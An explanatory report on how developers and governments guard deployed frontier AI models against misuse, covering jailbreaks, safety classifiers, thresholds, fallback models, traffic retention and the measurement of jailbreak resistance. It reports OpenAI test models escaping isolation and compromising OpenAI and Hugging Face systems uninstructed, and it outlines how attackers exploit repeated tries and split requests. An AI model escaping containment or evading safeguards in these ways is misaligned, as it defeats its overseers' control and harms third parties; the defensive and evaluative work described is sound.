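# Preventing misuse of deployed frontier AI models: technical safeguards and government access restrictions

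## What is misuse of a deployed AI model, and who can prevent it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can draft a letter, debug a program, explain a virology paper and work through a long technical task with little supervision. A model is deployed once people outside the company that built it can use it, through an app, a programming interface or downloaded files. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a deployed model to cause harm.

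Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which are any technical or operational measures that make misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect. Governments can examine a model before its release, limit who may use it, or force it offline, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### Developers and testing bodies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the two that went offline in June. Google makes Gemini. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their model files for anyone to download. The three American companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that documents its members' safety practices.

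The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on work with more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some still have not, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), but the centre is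 now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre's model evaluations from before the order use the name CAISI, which is still more familiar.

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to its official page.

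### What counts as misuse

AI models also do damage that nobody asked for, and the source of the instruction separates this from misuse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), formalizes this distinction. It concerns "control incidents", in which an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an outsider plants commands in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them, the agencies count the result as instructed because a malicious person directed it, regardless of how much of the work the agent did.

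A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Such an intrusion may look the same to the victim as a criminal's attack, but identity checks and account bans can't prevent it because no malicious user is involved.

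Theft of a model's files is a separate problem from misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Theft belongs in the first group, and the developer defends against it with computer security. A thief who then uses the stolen model to plan an attack is misusing it, but the checks on the developer's own service no longer apply.

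Some defences work against both misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats these as separate dangers of a public release and includes monitoring among the protections. Monitoring can catch a criminal using the model or an agent that has strayed from its task.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and dual use

Policy concentrates on a few kinds of harm that could be very large. CAISI names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangers from models that act autonomously.

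Cyberattacks became the main misuse concern during 2026. In late 2023, the models that AISI tested could do apprentice-level cyber tasks. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete a task that normally requires a human with more than ten years' experience. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's internal risk framework. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

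The ability to find software flaws is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can repair them, but an attacker can use the same ability to break in. Training data on pathogens poses the same problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

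Developers filter training data to remove dangerous knowledge, but the Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why filtering is not enough on its own. Removing everything with a harmful application would make the model much less useful in medicine, science and security. A model may also combine harmless-looking knowledge, such as general chemistry and an unrelated optimisation method, into a dangerous capability. And users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or by training the model further. Most of the capability therefore stays in the model, and the developer tries to control who uses it and for what.

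### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer's control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner manages, and each request passes through them. The developer can therefore record what users ask, put a new filter in front of the model, replace a faulty version quickly, close an account or shut down the service.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines, make them install a patch, or recall their copies. Owners can also weaken the protections built into the model by training their copy further. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of retraining on a small set of examples may restore knowledge that a developer has tried to erase. A firm that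 offers an open-weight model as a service can add its own filters, but users can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

Open-weight models matter more for misuse because they are capable. In late 2025 they trailed the best closed models by four to eight months, according to outside data that UK AI Security Institute researchers cite, and the gap had narrowed over two years. CAISI now evaluates open-weight models as they appear, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out that June.

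### The path from intention to harm

Someone who means to do serious harm with a model's help has five things to accomplish:

1. obtain access to a capable model;
2. get past its safeguards;
3. receive help that is better than other tools would give;
4. avoid detection;
5. carry out the attack.

The steps are only loosely ordered, since avoiding detection continues throughout. Imperfect measures can still be worth having because an attempt must succeed at every step. Its chance of success is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given success at the first, and so on. If each chance were one half, about 3% of attempts would succeed, and halving any one of these chances would halve that percentage.

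This arithmetic doesn't hold for real attackers, who can try again or switch to another model when one refuses. A person who can defeat an identity check is also probably better than average at hiding from monitors. Attackers who get past one layer of defence are therefore more likely to get past the next, so adding layers helps most against unskilled attackers.

#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a developer has trained a homework tutor model to give hints and refuse to give finished answers. A phrasing that gets the tutor to write one essay on *Hamlet* but fails on the next assignment is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, such as a text that a pupil can paste above any exercise in any subject to get the full answer.

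Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than narrow ones because after one person does the work of finding one, anyone they tell can use it. They also suit long projects, since an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to start again with each new question, leaving more failed attempts for a monitor to notice. AISI's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, so a model's safeguards are best judged by how much work a jailbreak takes and how much it unlocks.

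#### Uplift

The danger of a jailbreak depends on the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the other tools that person could use. Human uplift studies measure this by comparing people working with AI to a "status quo" such as the internet, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes.

Readers of studies that compare people with and without a model can easily confuse an increase in the odds of success with an increase in the number of people who succeed. In a hypothetical study, 100 people who have never repaired a bicycle each try to fix a broken gear. Fifty have only the internet, and the other fifty also have a model. If 10 people succeed with the internet alone and 27 succeed with the model, the number of successes is 2.7 times higher with the model, but the odds of success are about 4.7 times higher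 (27:23 compared with 10:40).

AISI reports the same ratio for a much more dangerous task, writing laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. People without expertise who had frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judged feasibility on a ten-point scale and checked selected protocols in a laboratory. This is strong evidence that the models help novices write feasible protocols, but it doesn't show how many of them could have done the laboratory work, and an attack would require much more than a written protocol.

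Methods for such studies are not yet settled. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage. NIST's CAISI has published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Results depend heavily on what the model is compared with. A new hosted model may offer a great deal of uplift over a search engine but little over an open-weight model that the same person could download today.

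### Where each measure acts

The common measures bear on different parts of the path, and most of them lose their force once the weights are public.

| Measure | Who takes it | Step on which it acts | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: teaching the model to decline harmful requests | Developer | Getting past the safeguards | Comes with the files, but further training can remove it |
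| Safety classifiers: separate AI systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal signals | Developer | Getting past the safeguards | Only where a hosting firm chooses to run them |
| Monitoring of use | Developer | Avoiding detection | None on private machines |
| Account bans | Developer | Obtaining access, once monitoring has found a culprit | None |
| Identity checks | Developer | Obtaining access; avoiding detection | None |
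| Pre-release vetting | Developer and government testers | Getting past the safeguards; receiving better help | Useful only before publication |
| Access limits | Developer or government | Obtaining access | Very weak, since copies circulate |
| Shutdown | Developer or government | Obtaining access, for every user at once | Existing copies keep running |

In vetting, testers measure how much uplift a model gives and how easily its safeguards fail. Unlike the other measures, vetting prevents misuse only if someone acts on the results by repairing the safeguards, delaying the release or allowing fewer people to use the model.

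The measures also differ in how precisely they target misuse. A classifier judges each exchange separately, so the same service can help a hospital and refuse a poisoner, though it can also block legitimate requests or allow harmful ones. A clever prompt can't get around a shutdown, but a shutdown also denies the hospital access to the model. Trusted access is an intermediate option in which a developer gives vetted users, such as security researchers, a version with some safeguards lifted. It eases the dual-use problem only to the extent that the developer can tell defenders from impostors.

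No entry in the table addresses the last step, carrying out the attack. Defending against it falls to software companies that repair flaws, hospitals and the police. Developers can help them by sharing information and setting up early warnings, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. OpenAI wants governments and AI companies to give defenders advanced models now, during what it calls a "defender's window", before strong offensive capabilities spread. Repairing a flaw prevents attackers from exploiting it whichever model they use, including one that no developer or government can switch off.

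## How do the safeguards around a deployed model work?

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers of safeguards, most of them invisible to the user. Suppose a programmer pastes an online shop's code into Claude Fable 5 and asks it to find security flaws, then to write a program that uses one of them to break in. Fable 5's training may lead it to decline. Safety classifiers check the request and the answer, and can block the answer or hand the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic keeps the exchange for later review and can close the account if it finds a pattern of abuse.

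Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that none of these mechanisms is a perfect defence alone, but argues that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

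### Training the model to refuse

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of harmful requests paired with suitable replies. This makes the model more likely to decline similar requests. This tendency is part of the model's weights, so it needs no separate system and adds no delay.

A model can refuse part of a request and answer the rest. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was training its models in December 2025 to respond safely to harmful requests, as part of what it called a "layered safety stack". A safe response to the programmer might explain how to repair the flaw in the shop's code but leave out the program that exploits it.

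Refusal training has a built-in weakness because the same network interprets the user's instructions and determines whether to follow them. A prompt that changes the interpretation can therefore also change whether the model complies. The model also has little information for judging users' claims, such as whether a programmer who claims to own the shop is telling the truth.

### Classifiers on requests, answers and internal signals

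A safety classifier's only task is to estimate whether an exchange is dangerous. Its developer can retrain or replace it without changing the main model.

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous answer. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to look for harmful requests and harmful outputs.

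A classifier can also read the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, *p*, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Probes are cheap because the main model has already computed the activations.

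The amount of computation these systems need has shaped their design. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, early 2025) described separate classifiers for inputs and outputs that added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), introduced a two-stage system that requires less computation. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The probe can be very sensitive because its false alarms only trigger a second check, and most users never notice them.

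Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for three domains:

- **Cybersecurity.** These classifiers cover the exploitation of software flaws and other steps of an attack, such as moving from one computer to the next inside a network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, so at launch it covered most requests in both sciences.
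- **Distillation.** This means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's concern is that the copy could have nearly the same abilities and none of the safeguards.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. It estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later made them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit gives an attacker less information about what triggers it, but legitimate users can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's ability or a deliberate restriction.

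### How a classifier learns from written rules

A classifier needs many examples of what to block and what to allow. Real requests for help with a weapon are rare, so collecting enough of them would take too long. *Constitutional Classifiers* solved this by using a language model to generate the examples from a "constitution", a written list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

The homework tutor from the previous section shows how this works. Its developer wants a classifier that blocks finished answers and allows hints.

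1. The developer writes the rules. Explaining how to factorise an equation is allowed, for instance, and solving the exercise that a teacher has set is forbidden.
2. A language model writes thousands of conversations on both sides of each rule. It varies the subject, the language and the phrasing, and includes known styles of jailbreak.
3. The developer labels each conversation according to the rule that produced it and trains the classifier to predict the label.
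4. The developer tests the classifier on conversations that it has not seen, including ordinary traffic, and chooses how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier blocks it.
5. Testers try to get past the classifier. Their successes become new rules or new examples, and the developer trains it again.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If every training conversation about algebra were an attempt to cheat, the classifier would learn to block algebra. Synthetic examples (those that a model has generated) cover only the kinds of request that the rules mention or the model produces, so a classifier can do well on them and still fail on requests from real users.

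*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August 2026. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, or set of rules, to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests. In its tests, biology-related handovers to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

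### The four categories of cyber request

Cybersecurity is harder to divide into permitted and forbidden topics because much of it is dual use. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; removing stolen data | Block everything |
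| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information about systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
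| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Anthropic bans them because they are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorized it. A classifier has only the text of the request, so it can't confirm either. Making the classifier more accurate would not fully solve this, which is why trusted access relies on checking the user.

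Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop it from finding software flaws that only top experts could normally identify. But if many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. The boundary between the two dual-use categories therefore moves as other models improve.

The online shop's programmer would probably get help fixing a known flaw. Searching for new flaws could fall into either dual-use category, depending on how hard they were to find. The request for a program to break in would be high-risk at best. These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or automated ticket buying, but separate classifiers handle some activities of this kind.

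### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically scores each exchange, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system intervenes. Suppose scores run from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly dangerous). With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier stops only the most suspicious exchanges and misses some disguised attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches more attacks but also interrupts many more innocent people.

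Anthropic sets its thresholds low enough to catch requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In effect, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

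The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If disguising a dangerous request lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6, the request gets past a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.3. A weaker jailbreak may let through only harmless requests that the margin would otherwise block, which Anthropic regards as minor. Bypassing the classifier is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone establishes what the model did afterwards.

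A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but this lets more attacks through. The developer can also improve the classifier so that it scores harmless and harmful requests further apart, which interrupts fewer innocent users while still catching as many attacks. Anthropic says its August biology update improved the classifier in this way. However, the classifier it added in June to block one reported bypass caused more false alarms on harmless coding and debugging requests.

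### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million sessions with a model are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would flag 990 malicious sessions and about 400,000 others.

- Malicious sessions caught: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Innocent sessions flagged: 0.04 × 9,999,000 = 399,960
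- Share of flags that are right: 990 ÷ (990 + 399,960) ≈ 0.25%, or about 1 in 400

The number of malicious sessions is invented, but a 4% rate of false flags is realistic for a cautious launch. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Even if the classifier caught the last ten malicious sessions, it would still raise about 400 false flags for each correct one. Reducing false flags has a far larger effect. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.04% of innocent sessions, about 1 flag in 5 would be correct.

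The same example shows the trade-off in setting a threshold. Suppose a more lenient threshold catches 90% of malicious sessions and flags 0.5% of innocent ones.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions caught | 990 | 900 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | About 400,000 | About 50,000 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 400 | About 1 in 57 |

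The strict threshold catches 90 more malicious sessions but interrupts about 350,000 more innocent ones, or nearly 3,900 for each additional malicious session caught. That tradeoff would be unreasonable for preventing homework cheating, but it could be reasonable if one of the 90 sessions would have led to an attack on a hospital network. Whether it is reasonable also depends on what happens to the people the classifier flags by mistake.

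### Handing over to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system can pass the request to a less capable model and tell the user. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 for all three domains. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience for users than a refusal.

With 400 false alarms for every correct one, automatic bans would punish hundreds of thousands of innocent users to remove fewer than a thousand malicious sessions. Falling back to a weaker model instead would only give most of those users somewhat worse answers. Attackers would also gain little from the fallback, because anyone can use the weaker model directly. A large safety margin is tolerable because each mistake does little harm.

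The fallback model has to be weak in the domain the classifier protects, though it can be strong elsewhere. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which the company considered less able than Fable 5 to help a malicious user in that field. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. As fallback models improve, developers will have to keep checking that they are still safe.

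Handovers don't always go smoothly. Developers who reach Fable through the programming interface must set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. When Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 scored zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened. An interruption partway through a long task can do much more damage than one weak answer in a chat.

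### Stored traffic and account bans

When safeguards check each exchange separately, an attacker can try again after a block or split a harmful project into requests that look harmless individually.

If a classifier misses 1% of malicious attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, someone who keeps trying until they succeed triggers an average of 99 flags first. A system can use those flags to detect the repeated attempts and intervene, but only if it keeps a record across requests. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

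Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater ability, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. These records help Anthropic find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time a person accesses it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. An attacker could still spread a project over more than 30 days.

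Several flags on the same account are much more informative than one. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 2 million accounts with five sessions each, and 200 of those accounts are malicious. About 190 of the malicious accounts would trigger the classifier in all five sessions. If false alarms fell at random, almost no innocent accounts would do the same, since the chance of five false alarms in a row is about 1 in 10 million.

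However, false alarms cluster on certain accounts. A penetration tester, for example, may trigger the cyber classifier every day. If 2,000 of the accounts belong to such professionals, only about 1 in 12 accounts with five flags is malicious. That is far better than 1 in 400 and makes human review practical, but is still too low for automatic bans. A reviewer has to look at what the user was doing and may need to ask who they are.

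Distillation is especially hard to recognise from single requests. Each request may be as harmless as a question about French history, even when a million of them from coordinated accounts can supply the training data for a rival model. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Banning one account therefore achieves little, and bans work better when the developer can link accounts to each other or make new ones hard to open.

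### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, can search source code for vulnerabilities, whereas Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block the most difficult of these searches. Requests to do penetration testing, create exploits or find flaws in compiled programs (software without its readable source code) still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards.

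Some of that reduction comes from allowing an activity that Anthropic previously blocked, so the figure doesn't mean that the classifier became 60% more accurate. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had stronger cyber abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

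Anthropic describes finding flaws as defensive work that improves software security. Fable 5.1 is at least as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor, so the change depends on the judgement that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers as long as the model doesn't also write the exploits. A skilled attacker could still find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit alone or with another model.

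The release also changed how Anthropic stores data. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers keep their prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, where automated monitoring examines them. By default, the customer does any human review. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents this as a way to offer the privacy of not retaining data while still policing malicious use. The arrangement works well for catching a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it is less reassuring if the customer is the attacker, because the first human reviewer would then work for the organisation under suspicion.

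Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn. Until it is available, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention. The classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic can't search their traffic for patterns later because it isn't stored.

Fable 5.1 also made distillation harder by restricting how new API accounts can alter earlier parts of a conversation. This blocked a publicly documented method of extracting the model's reasoning. Existing accounts kept the old behaviour for the time being so that their owners' software would keep working.

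Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same basic structure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public one. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Thirty-day retention remains the default, with the same exception for eligible customers.

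### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI ties its safeguards to how capable a model is. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

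This remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach when it published a broader governance framework in May (OpenAI, 2026), and it is the background to GPT-5.6 and the Astra models that followed. Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity in September triggered the stricter requirement. By then, OpenAI had begun to rewrite its rules. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test. Those controls restrain a model inside the company but do little against a malicious customer.

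OpenAI's framework explains when the company requires safeguards and who approves them, whereas Anthropic's list of cyber categories shows which requests its classifiers should block. Outsiders can check Anthropic's list more easily, by sending a request from each category and seeing whether it is blocked.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, resembles OpenAI's. It defines "critical capability levels" and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google publicly releases a model that reaches one. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 describes refusal training and input filters for subjects including biological and chemical weapons. An input filter can stop a recognisably dangerous request before the model answers, but an output check is needed to catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless.

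## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) advises developers to write down, before testing their safeguards, what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they expect and what they are assuming. They should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular retests and decide whether all of this justifies deployment. The institute wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or check it. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) followed with an example of a full safety case.

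Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold up for several days against continuous attack by top experts. Its evidence came from fixed lists of requests, an automated attacker, a bug bounty and outside specialists.

### Fixed sets of harmful requests

The simplest method is to send a model a list of harmful requests and measure the share that get a harmful answer, called the attack success rate. If 12 of 200 requests succeed, the rate is 6%. The test is cheap and easy to repeat on each new version, but its usefulness depends on how well the requests are chosen.

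*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have led a model to violate OpenAI's policy. The original study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in that category for two GPT models, but those rates are weak evidence of how safe the models were.

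Testing with blunt requests also reveals little about classifiers. In Anthropic's routine test, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests with its classifiers running. Mythos 5 did so for 97.09% without them, and the difference is within the margin of error. Both versions have the same refusal training, and many of the policy areas are outside the classifiers' domains.

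On ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, even though nobody was trying to disguise the work.

Testers can also combine each request with known jailbreaks. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether they were sent alone or with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that an attacker can't succeed just by copying a jailbreak from a forum. It is much weaker evidence about new jailbreaks because, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. AISI needed only a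 few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single cyber questions.

### Repeated attempts

Persistence helps against the model as well as against its classifiers, because language models choose their words partly at random. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
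|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Practically 100% |

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own technique and 31% for a rival. The researchers had sampled 392 answers per request for their own technique and only one for the rival. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

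Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent power can come from sampling many answers.

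The formula can mislead if p is an average over different requests. If one request in ten has a 10% chance of success per try and the others have no chance, the average is 1%. The formula then gives 63% after 100 tries, but the attacker has answers to only about 10% of the requests. But people who learn from each refusal can raise their chances as they go. The developer can reduce the number of tries by closing accounts. If a ban follows the tenth try, a 1% chance per try gives the attacker about a 10% chance overall, unless they can open another account.

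### How graders judge the answers

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so language models do most of the grading. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used three automated graders for its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares the safeguards of models from four companies. The graders scored how fully an answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many harmful details from a checklist it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful jailbreak.

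FAR.AI's staff checked the graders against 600 answers that they had labelled by hand. According to Timm and colleagues, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The effect on a measured success rate is

measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate))

A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% (0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1), below FAR.AI's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. If those errors were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%. Some biology jailbreaks against an older Grok model did pass the bar, so the errors are evidently uneven. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the graders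 missed only 11% of successes.

Grading errors can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader correctly grades 80% of each model's answers. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader undercounts harmful answers from one model and overcounts them from the other. FAR.AI's graders missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok. Its hand-labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so FAR.AI couldn't estimate the share its graders would miss for those models.

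A panel of graders can reduce the influence of any single grader's mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used several independent judges for this reason. A panel helps less if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why a forbidden answer may be useless

A jailbreak can make a model break its rules without producing a useful answer. For example, a pupil might trick a homework tutor into writing a finished essay on *Hamlet*, but the essay won't earn a good mark if it gets the plot wrong. Answers about weapons or cyberattacks can also be vague, wrong or incomplete.

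Graders can check for detail more easily than for accuracy. FAR.AI required specific, relevant answers but did not directly assess whether they were correct or how much uplift they gave. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many checklist criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. This threshold excludes vague answers, but a confident, incorrect answer may still meet it.

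Researchers can estimate how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers by applying it to harmless questions with known answers. They call the drop in the model's score the "jailbreak tax". Cunningham and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

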